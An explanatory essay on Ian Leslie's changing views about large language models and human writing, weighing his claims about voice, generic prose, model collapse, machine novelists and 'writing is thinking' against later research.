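# Ian Leslie on large language models and why human writing still matters

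## December 2022: Leslie's first response to ChatGPT

Ian Leslie is a British author and journalist who writes about psychology, culture and technology. He began his career as a creative strategist at advertising agencies in London and New York. His books include *Curious*, *Conflicted* and *John & Paul*, about Lennon and McCartney, and he writes a Substack newsletter called The Ruffian. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Leslie has asked several times what a human writer supplies that a machine does not. His first attempt at an answer, *The Struggle To Be Human*, appeared within weeks of the release and discusses people more than software.

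### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that might follow. After "the cat sat on the", "mat" might get 40 per cent, "floor" 15 per cent and "parliament" almost nothing. The software draws one token, usually favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has produced a whole essay.

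In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this produces a model whose probabilities match the text in the collection. This model, called a base model, can continue a document but answers questions unreliably, so developers put it through post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on sample requests paired with good answers. They then collect human feedback by having people compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Further training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. Much of what a user notices about a chatbot, such as its helpful tone, comes from post-training.

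### The essay's argument

Leslie found the early experiments with ChatGPT dazzling. People had posted household advice in the style of the King James Bible, a sonnet about nuclear deterrence and an essay on the measurement of poverty. But the academic who posted the poverty essay said it read like the work of a student who was winging it, and Leslie agreed. The prose was fluent and could have come from anyone. He called the program a machine for "plausible bullshit", but did not mean this entirely as an insult, since he thought first drafts were bullshit too and a chatbot might help early in a project.

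Leslie was more interested in ChatGPT's resemblance to student essays than in the machine itself. He drew on the author and educator John Warner, who argues that American schools teach rules for good writing instead of writing. Pupils get a five-paragraph template, a list of approved transitions and even a correct number of sentences per paragraph, so they never have to work out for themselves how to structure a piece. The philosopher Zena Hitz put the complaint more sharply, saying the problem is that "we stopped caring whether our students could think". On this view, ChatGPT passes for a student because students had already learned to write like a program. Leslie extended the point to culture at large, arguing that machines are getting better at imitating people and that people have made this easier by becoming more like machines.

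Pop music is his main example. In "Every Breath You Take" by The Police, the singer circles one phrase over one riff until the bridge, the contrasting middle section, where the key changes and his grief comes out. Leslie thinks the key change gives the listener the same release that the singer feels. He says bridges have nearly vanished from recent pop, and he reproduces a chart showing a decline in key changes too. He offers several reasons. Hip-hop is complex in rhythm and sound more than in harmony. Songwriters now work on screens, with software that stacks drums, bass and guitar in layers, so they think more about which layer to add and less about where the song should go next. And Spotify uses machine learning to find what holds listeners' attention and promotes songs that fit the pattern, which gives musicians a reason to follow it. He allows for exceptions, such as Taylor Swift's bridges.

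Leslie argues that Hollywood has gone the same way. He cites Derek Thompson of the Atlantic, who observed that the lists of the ten biggest films at the American box office in 2019 and 2022 are nearly the same, each with two Marvel sequels, a reboot of a 1990s blockbuster and a Batman spin-off. Studios use data to find out what audiences respond to, then repeat it. Leslie grants that the best franchise films show wit and skill, but thinks any template can express only so much of human experience.

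His last case is politics. A program that classifies images must label a picture as either containing a car or not; it has no category for "car-ish". Leslie says argument on social media now works in much the same way, with everyone treated as either racist or anti-racist, woke or anti-woke, and a script ready for each side. He describes himself as woke-sceptical and says the formulaic quality of wokeness bothers him more than its positions do.

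Leslie's remedy draws on Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, which warns that people are losing control of the world to models, meaning formal and often numerical specifications of what exists and what we want. He advises us to take seriously what nobody can measure, leave room for ambiguity and mad ideas, and refuse to make a move only because someone taught it to us. "We should strive to be difficult to model," he writes. Much of this depends on voice, by which he means more than style. A voice forms from what a person chooses to know and care about, and from how they think. His example is Bob Dylan, whose voice fitted no template for success and whose mistakes were interesting. Leslie says ChatGPT has the information and skill to write decent articles, but its voice is "by definition generic".

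### Early reception

The essay led to Leslie's appearance on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's interview podcast, on 9 January 2023. According to the episode's description, EconTalk's *Ian Leslie on Being Human in the Age of AI* (2023), Leslie was at first struck by how human the chatbot's dialogue was, then decided that he had the matter backwards and that robotic people were the greater worry. He and Roberts also discussed how education wears down the rougher, more interesting edges of the mind.

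In a comment beneath the essay, one reader raised a risk that Leslie had not. People who rely on models to think for them may get worse at making decisions when no useful model exists, because the situation is unique or has too many unknowns. They may also get worse at noticing that a model is wrong or that someone is misusing it, especially if they adopted it to avoid arguing about its assumptions. The commenter was using "model" in Christian's broad sense, and the other half of the comment concerned politicians' "lines to take". Still, this seems a more serious worry than blandness, because a formulaic song does its listeners little harm, while people who have lost the habit of checking a model may not notice its errors until a decision has gone wrong.

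### What the key-change chart supports

The chart comes from the musician and data analyst Chris Dalla Riva, who set out to hear every number one in the history of the Billboard Hot 100. That meant 1,143 songs released between 1958 and 2022 (Dalla Riva, 2022, *The Death of the Key Change*). Because this is a full count of American number ones, the decline itself looks solid, but its cause is less certain. Dalla Riva blames "the rise of hip-hop and the growing popularity of digital music production" (quoted in the Cape Breton Spectator's *Fast & Curious*, 2022). Leslie repeats both causes and seems to have added the streaming algorithm, the cause most important to his thesis, himself.

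Algorithms may have helped to keep key changes rare, but they cannot have started the decline. Dalla Riva dates it to after 1990, and Spotify did not launch until 2008. Leslie also makes a smaller mistake in reading the chart. He credits Radiohead and Nirvana with part of the earlier abundance of key changes, but neither band ever had a Hot 100 number one, so neither can have affected the line.

Key changes may also not measure what Leslie wants them to. He separates the organic kind, found in a good bridge, from the "gearshift", an easy lift near the end of a song, as in "I Wanna Dance With Somebody" and "Livin' on a Prayer". According to the Cape Breton Spectator, the type heard in those two songs made up 52 per cent of key changes in number ones between 1958 and 1990. So about half of the key changes pop lost were of a kind Leslie does not much admire. Dalla Riva himself concedes that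 key changes can be trite.

The software explanation supports Leslie's argument better. If a screen full of layers leads songwriters to stop asking where a song is going, then a tool has changed how people compose, and it did so long before ChatGPT. This claim is narrower and more believable than the claim that people reshape themselves to suit algorithms. The other two cases are weaker evidence. Two years of box-office lists show that sequels sell, but studios could have learned that without machine learning, and the politics passage offers an analogy but no data.

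Later research does find people's writing converging. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that variation in the complexity of online writing fell sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and that heavier use of LLMs continued to predict less variation afterwards. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used commercial detection software and found that 56 per cent of university applicants in the latest cycle had submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly machine-written. These people were using machines to write for them, so the figures cannot test Leslie's 2022 claim that people had become formulaic unaided.

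### Is machine prose more uniform than human prose?

Leslie based his judgement that ChatGPT's writing was generic on a few weeks of examples. The most directly relevant comparison uses student writing, as he did. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity* (2025), Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 college admissions essays and measured how many new ideas each additional essay contributed. Human essays contributed more than essays by GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, and the gap widened as more essays were added. The gap persisted when the researchers changed the prompts and settings.

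Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, tested whether the machine was leaving out only bad ideas. They took 1,600 admissions essays that students had written before ChatGPT existed and had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 1,000 more to the same prompts. They then scored each essay on how far its sentences fell outside, or between, the common clusters of ideas. The human essays scored about one standard deviation higher on average. Among the human essays, those furthest from the model's usual ideas got higher creativity ratings, and the students who wrote them had slightly better test scores and college grades. One weakness is that the creativity ratings, unlike the grades, came from software trained on experts' judgements. In a shorter task, listing unusual uses for a brick, people also gave a wider range of answers than 66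 models pooled together.

This complicates what Leslie took from Warner and Hitz. The students in the sample had presumably had years of the schooling Warner describes, yet their writing still covered a much wider range than the machine's. The genre may have helped them, since a personal statement, unlike an essay on measuring poverty, draws on the writer's own life.

The evidence on how far all models think alike is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and found that different models gave nearly the same answers. In its best-known example, metaphors about time fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found many more than two groups. They also showed that changing the prompt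 makes answers more varied, and pointed out that the original work had collected no human answers for comparison. Any two replies to the same prompt will look somewhat alike, whether people or models write them. Even so, 80.5 per cent of the 750 time metaphors in the newer study involved a river. Without knowing how many people would also choose a river, it is hard to say how much this counts against the models. The admissions-essay studies should carry more weight because they have human baselines.

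### Generic by definition, or by training?

Leslie gives no argument for "by definition". One possible argument, which Moon, Johnson and colleagues roughly make, is that a program that predicts likely text will lean towards common phrases and ideas. They add that the usual settings for drawing tokens filter out the unlikely ones. But prediction alone does not require sameness. If a base model matched human writing perfectly, and the software drew tokens strictly according to their probabilities, the output would be as varied as the writing it was trained on.

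Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the stage of post-training at which models' output loses variety. They used Olmo 3, a family of small open models whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training, and had each copy write 16 stories per prompt. The base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones. After full post-training the figure fell to about 2.6, although the wording became more varied. Across 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning on the output of two other models removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety, compared with 38 per cent for a version trained on broader sources. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one stock AI story, featuring the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in a single model's post-training data.

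Preference training can narrow the output further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that, of two equally correct answers, people tend to favour the one to which a base model already gives a higher probability. The standard training objective rewards high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the original model. If raters' scores include a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability, the optimal probabilities are the original ones raised to the power 1 + α/β and then rescaled. If three equally good metaphors start at 60, 30 and 10 per cent and the power is 3, they finish at about 89, 11 and 0.4 per cent.

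So "by definition" is too strong. The same work reports that some models are more varied than their target after fine-tuning, and that further fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. Sameness seems to result mostly from how companies train chatbots, and they have reasons for training them that way. In the Olmo 3 experiment, an LLM judge preferred the post-trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The judge was also post-trained, so it may be biased towards such stories, but few people who have read a base model's fiction would expect human readers to prefer it.

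Variety is also a poor measure of voice. These studies count differences between answers to the same prompt, and a writer with a strong voice might score badly, since sixteen Dylan songs on one subject would probably all sound like Dylan. A base model scores well because each answer sounds like a different writer. Leslie's account of voice depends on choosing what to know and care about. If voice requires a person who cares, a model has no voice however it writes, and no sample of its prose could show otherwise. If he means a quality that readers can recognize in the prose, better training might produce it, and researchers could find out by showing the prose to readers.

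## 2023: whether a language model could write a prize-winning novel

Two months after calling ChatGPT a machine for plausible bullshit, Leslie was less sure what to make of it. He had been leaning towards the view of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, who argued that a chatbot only simulates reasoning by matching patterns and guessing what comes next. Marcus thought it had no concept of truth, so its essays were boilerplate, wrong, or both. Leslie also liked a comparison by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web". A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a photograph's detail, so the image approximates the original.

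In *The Real Black Mirror*, published on 25 February 2023, Leslie admitted that he had found this scepticism comforting, because a mindless copyist was not going to take over the world. But researchers had since found results suggesting that Marcus and Chiang's account was incomplete. Leslie described those results only to paying subscribers. Even without them, the essay's main comparison shows how far his mood had shifted. John Dee, the Elizabethan mathematician and magus, used a polished obsidian mirror to conjure visions and talk to angels. Leslie argues that sixteenth-century magic was never a convenience, because people believed that the spirits were capricious, had purposes of their own and might harm whoever summoned them.

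Two weeks later, in *What machines don't know* (2023), Leslie argued that AI makes the humanities more important. He had long sided with C. P. Snow, who complained in 1959 that British intellectuals could quote Shakespeare but knew nothing of the second law of thermodynamics. Leslie now cited the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch against Snow. She argued that there is only one culture, that people have to use words to discuss even the place of science, and that knowing about Shakespeare will always matter more than knowing about any scientist. Leslie thinks her argument is more right now than when she made it.

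In June Leslie interviewed David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, for *FLASHPOINTS #12* (2023). Krakauer rejected the claim that LLMs are smarter than people, which he compared to calling a car a faster runner. He defined intelligence as "doing the most with the least". Newton's laws, for example, fit on one page and replace long tables of planetary positions, whereas he saw an LLM as a giant library that answers as a very good librarian would. He thought the models had intuition but no principles to check it against, and that they relied on "parasitic experience" taken from other people's lives. Two weeks later, the same idea and nearly the same word appeared in Leslie's essay on machine novelists.

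### The case for a machine novelist

*When will an AI win the Booker?* (2023) appeared on 1 July in The Ruffian and on the website of the Booker Prize, one of the leading awards for fiction in English. It opens with an imagined scene in November 2040, in which the novelist Sally Rooney opens an envelope and announces that an AI has won. Leslie is not sure he believes this will happen, but he makes a careful case for it.

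Leslie starts with genre fiction. ChatGPT had written him a creditable scene in which Inspector Maigret, Georges Simenon's detective, visits a gym, and he suspected that it had learned about Simenon mostly from online articles. A successor trained on all the novels might write a Simenon novel indistinguishable from a real one. Leslie argues that literary authors have patterns too, in answer to the possible objection that Booker novels, unlike detective stories, don't follow rules. A model trained on all of Kazuo Ishiguro's work could pick up his cool, plain style, his narrators who struggle to communicate, and his recurring themes of memory and self-deception. Readers value such writers partly for their consistency, and a consistent voice is "by definition, replicable to some degree".

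Leslie imagines asking a future model for a novel about a female terrorist in Chicago in 1968 that blends Hilary Mantel, Cormac McCarthy and Dostoevsky. Nobody would recognise the result as the work of any one of them. He says human originality also comes from combining existing stories and styles in odd ways. If a model could do that well enough, readers could order novels for themselves, and novelists would become as obsolete as town criers.

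Seven months earlier, Leslie had called ChatGPT's voice generic by definition. Both statements could be true, since one is about how a chatbot writes by default and the other is about what it could copy. But together they make a weaker case for voice than the first essay did. If a machine can copy a voice, a distinctive voice no longer shows that a person wrote the book, and the defence of human novelists has to rest on something else.

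### Why Leslie rejects it

His first reason is that LLMs are backward-looking. They imitate human text and lose something in the copying, so a model trained on Mozart produces Salieri at best, and its imitation of Ishiguro would only be "Ishiguro-ish". Later models will train on these imperfect copies, then on copies of those copies, until "everything degrades to garbage". Computer scientists call this model collapse. Leslie concludes that novelists and other artists will have to keep supplying new ideas and finding language for new experiences, though he would be wary of letting a model write their first drafts.

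Leslie uses Chiang's blurry JPEG analogy again in the July essay, four months after writing that there was more to the story than Chiang allowed, but he does not mention the surprising results from his February essay. The two positions are compatible if a model can reason better than Chiang thought but still has nothing to reason about except other people's writing. Leslie does not say this explicitly, though, and readers of the February essay might wonder whether he still had doubts about the analogy.

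His second reason is based on a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. He had already titled a post after it near the start of the year (The Ruffian's *Sitemap*, 2023). A puzzle, such as a crossword or a Poirot case, is over when the last piece of information arrives. A mystery, such as the nature of desire, gets deeper the more one learns about it. Readers love to talk about what the green light meant to Gatsby because they will never know. Leslie applies Picasso's complaint that computers "can only give you answers" to LLMs, which he says write what is already known.

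Language models know only words, and have never walked barefoot on grass or opened a cellar door. Leslie admits that people don't fully grasp such experiences either, but he thinks being alive gives us "a strong sniff" of them, which lets us describe the world more faithfully. He ends with Italo Calvino, who thought writers always write about something they don't know. Calvino compared whatever is trying to emerge from the other side of words to tapping on a prison wall.

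### Does machine text ruin the models trained on it?

Model collapse begins with the loss of whatever is rare in the training data. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 words contains "gloaming" once. A model that matches the corpus exactly gives the word a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the model then writes 1,000 words, the chance that "gloaming" never comes up is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't come up, a second model trained only on the new text gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can bring it back. Even if it comes up two or three times, it can still disappear in a later generation. Overall, the chance that it has gone after ten generations is about 84 per cent. For a word that appeared ten times in the original corpus, the chance is about 18 per cent, and for one that appeared a hundred times it is close to zero.

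*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that in simple models like this one, the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original corpus, so forgetting is slow when there is plenty of text. Real systems may forget faster because generated text already tends to leave out rare content, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out. Leslie had the mechanism about right. The forgetting would probably also hurt literature early, because distinctive sentences are rare.

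But the example depends on discarding the original corpus. If developers keep the old text and add each new batch to it, "gloaming" always appears at least once. The random error also shrinks, because when the pool holds t batches, the next one makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the new total. It therefore adds only 1/(t + 1)² as much variance to the word's frequency as replacing the whole pool with a single batch would. These fractions (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on) sum to about 0.645, so by this measure an endless run of machine-written batches does less damage than one round of replacement.

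Experiments support this. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and worked through the mathematics of simpler models. It assumed a deliberately pessimistic scenario in which people post machine-written text online unchecked and developers train the next model on all of it. The models did not collapse as long as the older data was kept in the training set.

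Some later work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from getting better at generalising, although it agrees that accumulating data carefully can prevent a catastrophe. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), larger models are more prone to collapse and a collapsed model is nearly impossible to rescue, so it is critical to keep a high enough proportion of real data. A model that stops improving would worry the company that makes it, but its output would still be far from garbage.

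Human writing does protect models from collapse, as Leslie thought, but developers can use old writing, such as *Middlemarch*, and don't need new novels for this purpose. There is better evidence for a milder loss, the drop in variety that Karouzos and colleagues found after training models on other models' output. Leslie also thought novelists were needed because somebody has to find words for new experiences, and that reason does not depend on model collapse.

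### Can a model copy a novelist?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) came close to testing whether a machine imitating Ishiguro would produce only something Ishiguro-ish. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes, which are master's degrees in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Three writers imitated each author. The chatbot models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample extracts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

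The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose, leaving out the passages on which they had based the writing task. Readers saw one human and one machine passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose either the better written of the two or the one closer in style to a genuine passage by the author. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

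The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine, with odds ratios in brackets.

| Readers | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | 29% (0.16) | 27% (0.13) | 74% (8.16) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | 51% (1.06) | 57% (1.82) | 80% (16.65) | 70% (5.42) |

The paper gives the odds ratios first, and these look more dramatic because each is roughly the square of the ordinary odds. Winning 74 per cent of comparisons means odds of about 2.85 to 1, and 2.85 squared is about 8.1. Reversing this calculation gives the percentages for the prompted models.

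Trained readers disliked what the models wrote with prompting alone, much as Leslie might have predicted, but fine-tuning reversed their verdict. The fine-tuned models came out ahead on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 3 per cent of their passages, compared with 97 per cent of the prompted ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues think the verdict changed partly because fine-tuning removed clichés that had put trained readers off. Training and running a model cost a median of $81 per author.

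The study is good evidence for Leslie's claim that a machine can replicate a voice, but weaker evidence against the Salieri remark. Readers compared the machine's imitation of Atwood with a talented student's, not with Atwood's own writing, so the study found that the machine was a better Salieri than the student. The models also worked from a description of a real passage and had to write only 450 words, whereas the author of a Booker novel has to decide what happens over three hundred pages and why it matters.

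Leslie gave another reason for caution that December, although he was not writing about fiction. *Seduced By The Machine* (2023) returns to his older worry that people are becoming more like machines. It draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who uses the term "value capture" for when a metric replaces what a person originally cared about. Someone who wants to feel healthy ends up chasing a higher step count. American law schools were quite varied until they all started pursuing the same ranking. A pop musician who writes for Spotify downloads has accepted Spotify's definition of success, and may never find a voice by trial and error.

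A win rate in blind comparisons is the same kind of metric. If publishers used it to pick manuscripts, they would get prose that does well in short samples, and novelists would learn to write it. Literary prizes can have a similar effect on writers who want to win them, so the Booker is a slightly odd test for Leslie to have chosen.

### What the Riemann proof changes

The claim that models write only what is already known was reasonable in July 2023 but is no longer true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The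 next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

It is harder to judge how new the ideas are. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The neuroscientist Tony Zador used software to sort the steps of five proofs, two found with AI and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he reports that the Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any of the others, and that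 29 per cent of its links joined different fields. Zador, who cautions that he is not a mathematician, writes that on mathematicians' reading so far, Claude did not have to invent a new kind of mathematics. He attributes its success to searching every field at once.

That sounds much like the account of originality in the half of the Booker essay where Leslie argued for the machines. In mathematics, at least, a system trained on what people have already written can recombine it into something nobody knew, so relying on past writing is less of a handicap than he supposed.

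The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence about novels. The hypothesis is a puzzle in Leslie's sense, and a proof settles it. Lean can check each step of a proof, so a system can try many arguments and keep the ones that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". No program can check a novel the way Lean checks a proof. The nearest substitute is readers' preferences, and training on preferences can make a model's output more uniform. Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof does not carry over far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

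Some mathematicians' and philosophers' reactions might have pleased Leslie, because they resemble Picasso's complaint. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. Krakauer made a similar point when he praised Newton's single page for doing the most with the least, a standard that 17 million lines falls far short of.

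This may not last. Within five days somebody had posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks Rubinstein collected in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems.

Mathematicians have received an answer that leaves them more curious than before, which suggests that puzzles and mysteries are less distinct than Leslie's argument requires. Readers argue about the green light because of what is on the page, whatever Fitzgerald knew about it. That a chatbot answers people's questions doesn't mean its stories must be closed in the same way. Leslie would have to show that only a writer struggling with something beyond their grasp can produce a page like Fitzgerald's. Calvino's remark expresses that belief beautifully but gives little reason to hold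 it. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers about style and quality but not whether a passage stayed with them, so their study cannot settle the matter either.

The point about bodily experience seems stronger to me than the one about answers, but it is also harder to test. Hilary Mantel had to build the court of Henry VIII from documents, but she knew what cold and fear felt like and could tell whether a sentence described them accurately. A fine-tuned model has only text to work from, yet readers in the experiment did not seem to mind, perhaps because the writers in its training data had already described what they felt and noticed. If so, the model should fail first on experiences nobody has written about yet, such as a new illness or a kind of work that did not exist ten years ago. Someone who has lived through such an experience has an advantage, at least until the first few good accounts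 are in print.

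## 2025 to spring 2026: using chatbots but not for drafting

In January 2025 Leslie published a list of more than forty requests he had made to chatbots. He called it "How I Use ChatGPT" because more people knew that name, although he mostly used Claude, the only chatbot he paid for. He asked whether he could put Jerusalem artichokes in an oxtail stew, what to do about a client whose payment was three months late, and who Netaji was, after the character reappeared on page 623 of *A Suitable Boy*. He also asked for a plot summary as he started each book of the *Iliad*. Some of his friends thought a chatbot was just a posh Google, and he told readers, "You're probably not using it enough."

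A few of the requests concern his own prose. He asked for a weaker synonym for "hero" and for a verb to go before "benediction". He pasted in a finished newsletter piece and asked for a check of its spelling, grammar, flow and clarity, and he asked how best to cut another piece by 30 per cent. He never asked for a draft, but cutting nearly a third of a piece goes well beyond proofreading because it means deciding which points matter least. Leslie says most of his prompts began a longer exchange, so he may have taken advice on the cuts and made them himself.

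In June 2025, in the notes to his podcast, *Ian Leslie talks to the most interesting people he knows* (2025), Leslie said that ChatGPT and Claude had become quite good at writing. His reason for avoiding machine drafts was not that he thought them badly written.

### The case against generated drafts

A year after the list, Leslie (2026), in *How Not To Use AI*, gave readers three rules, the first of which was not to let AI write for them. His example was a LinkedIn post full of staccato sentences, hysterical metaphors and the "This isn't X—it's Y" construction. He objects that these markers reveal that AI wrote the post. People post on LinkedIn to show that they are interesting thinkers, so readers must believe that the words and thoughts are theirs, and readers recoil from artificial prose much as they do from over-filled lips. He also objects that the markers are already clichés. He calls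 a cliché that obviously came from an AI "a kind of double absence", because any cliché already marks the absence of the writer's mind.

Both objections depend on how chatbots write now. Leslie admits that the aversion might fade, and that with AI, as with plastic surgery, people notice the botched jobs more than the successful ones. A careful user may therefore have little to fear. The fine-tuned models that imitated novelists in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment had already lost many of the clichés that put trained readers off.

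The blogger Johanna Larsson raises a related objection in *The social contract of writing*, quoting a document about LLM use from the company Oxide. Readers normally presume that the writer has worked harder than they will have to, so when they struggle with an idea, they keep reading, trusting that the writer understands it. Generated prose undermines that trust even if it is correct and well written. Larsson no longer uses LLMs even to check spelling, which is stricter than Leslie's rule and stricter than this argument requires, since a writer who gets help with spelling has still done the hard part.

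Leslie's remaining reasons concern the writer. He doesn't generate drafts because "the drafting of a thought is the thinking of it", and adds, "I wish this weren't true, I resent it, I can't fight it". He thinks that even with a detailed prompt, a generated draft will be emptier and less like its author than one written from scratch. He doesn't trust editing to fix it either, because once the draft is in front of him it keeps "blotting out my own words", and its oily tone is as hard to get rid of as rising damp. Apart from the remark about tone, these reasons would apply even if chatbots wrote beautifully. A beautiful draft might be worse, since the writer would see less reason to change it.

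### How Leslie changed his mind about first drafts

Leslie was more relaxed about drafting with chatbots in December 2022, when he thought that first drafts were bullshit anyway and a chatbot might help early in a project. By July 2023 he no longer thought so. In the Booker essay, which the prize's website ran as *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*, he treated the pain of writing a first draft as the pain of thinking hard.

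Ted Chiang may have influenced Leslie, who took the blurry JPEG comparison from an essay in which Chiang also discussed drafting. In the passage that Longreads reproduced in February 2023, Chiang says that writers sometimes discover their original ideas only by writing. He also rejects as superficial the resemblance behind Leslie's 2022 remark, that a chatbot's output looks rather like a human first draft. Chiang argues that a person's first draft is an original idea expressed badly, accompanied by a sense of how far it falls short, whereas a chatbot supplies an unoriginal idea expressed clearly. Editing can fix the expression but can't make the idea original.

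Leslie's 2026 version goes further, because he drops Chiang's "sometimes" and says that the drafting is the thinking. He kept to the rule that spring. On 23 May, in *Why Writers Should Use AI More*, Leslie (2026) now urged literary people to use the technology more, "but not to do their writing for them!" He also mentioned a recent post on AI and writing, probably *Thinking By Hand*, which had come out between 25 April and 16 May.

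### Is writing the only way to think?

"Writing is thinking" can mean that writing is one way of thinking, that it is the only way, or that people who delegate their writing get worse at thinking. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first claim. The rhetoric scholar Linda Flower and the psychologist John Hayes observed in 1981 that writers keep moving between planning, putting things into words and reviewing, and often discover their goals as they draft. Later researchers distinguished "knowledge telling", in which writers record what they already know, from "knowledge transforming", which involves much more thinking and changes what they understand.

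Taken literally, Leslie's sentence means that drafting is the only way to think a thought. The literary scholar James O'Sullivan, who does not mention Leslie, gives the fullest argument for something close to this in *Writing is thinking*. He says that before prompting a chatbot, a person has a hunch, which is compatible with thousands of statements, many of them contradictory. Drafting is how the person finds out which of them they can defend. A chatbot returns one of these statements, and the user cannot know whether they would have arrived at the same one by drafting.

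Suppose someone has a hunch that working from home has made offices less friendly. They might mean that colleagues who rarely meet don't become friends, or that the friendliest people are the ones who stay at home. If the first is true, calling everyone back might take years to restore the old atmosphere, but if the second is true, it would do so at once. Someone drafting the argument will probably notice the difference when they try to write what to do about it. A chatbot may blend the two explanations smoothly, and the person may feel that the result is just what they meant.

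Dictation looks like a counterexample, since Milton and, in his later years, Henry James dictated their books, and nobody doubts that they thought them up. O'Sullivan answers that they still produced the words themselves, and that the long qualifying clauses of James's late style show how a change of method changes the thought. This is a good answer, but it implies that writing is not the only way to think something through. If speaking works, arguing with a friend or a chatbot might too, as long as the person has to state a position and defend it. Leslie's list includes requests of roughly this kind, such as asking for the counter-arguments to a long essay. People also think without forming sentences, as when a chess player works out a combination.

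So the claim that writing is the only way to think is false, and Leslie probably didn't mean it so strictly. O'Sullivan's version is more modest and more believable. He accepts that people can write grant applications on autopilot, but says that when thinking goes into a piece of prose, that thinking is never complete before the writer finds the words.

The designer Andy Budd works in a way that falls between dictating and delegating. Budd (2026) talks a long stream of consciousness into ChatGPT, has it produce a rough draft and then often edits the result. He has put the ideas into words, so on O'Sullivan's account he has done much of the thinking. But ChatGPT adds the order and the connections, which can change the meaning. If someone dictates that sales fell and that the manager left, a tidy draft may say that sales fell because the manager left, and the speaker has to notice that they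 never said "because". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything* objects even to drafts made from dictated thoughts, partly because AI prose is wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

Budd also argues that a ban on chatbots would be unfair. Politicians have speechwriters and founders have ghostwriters, so a ban would mostly silence people who can't afford staff. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who calls machine drafts cheating, but a weak one to Leslie's argument, because a politician who reads out somebody else's speech may not have thought it through either.

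### The case for delegating

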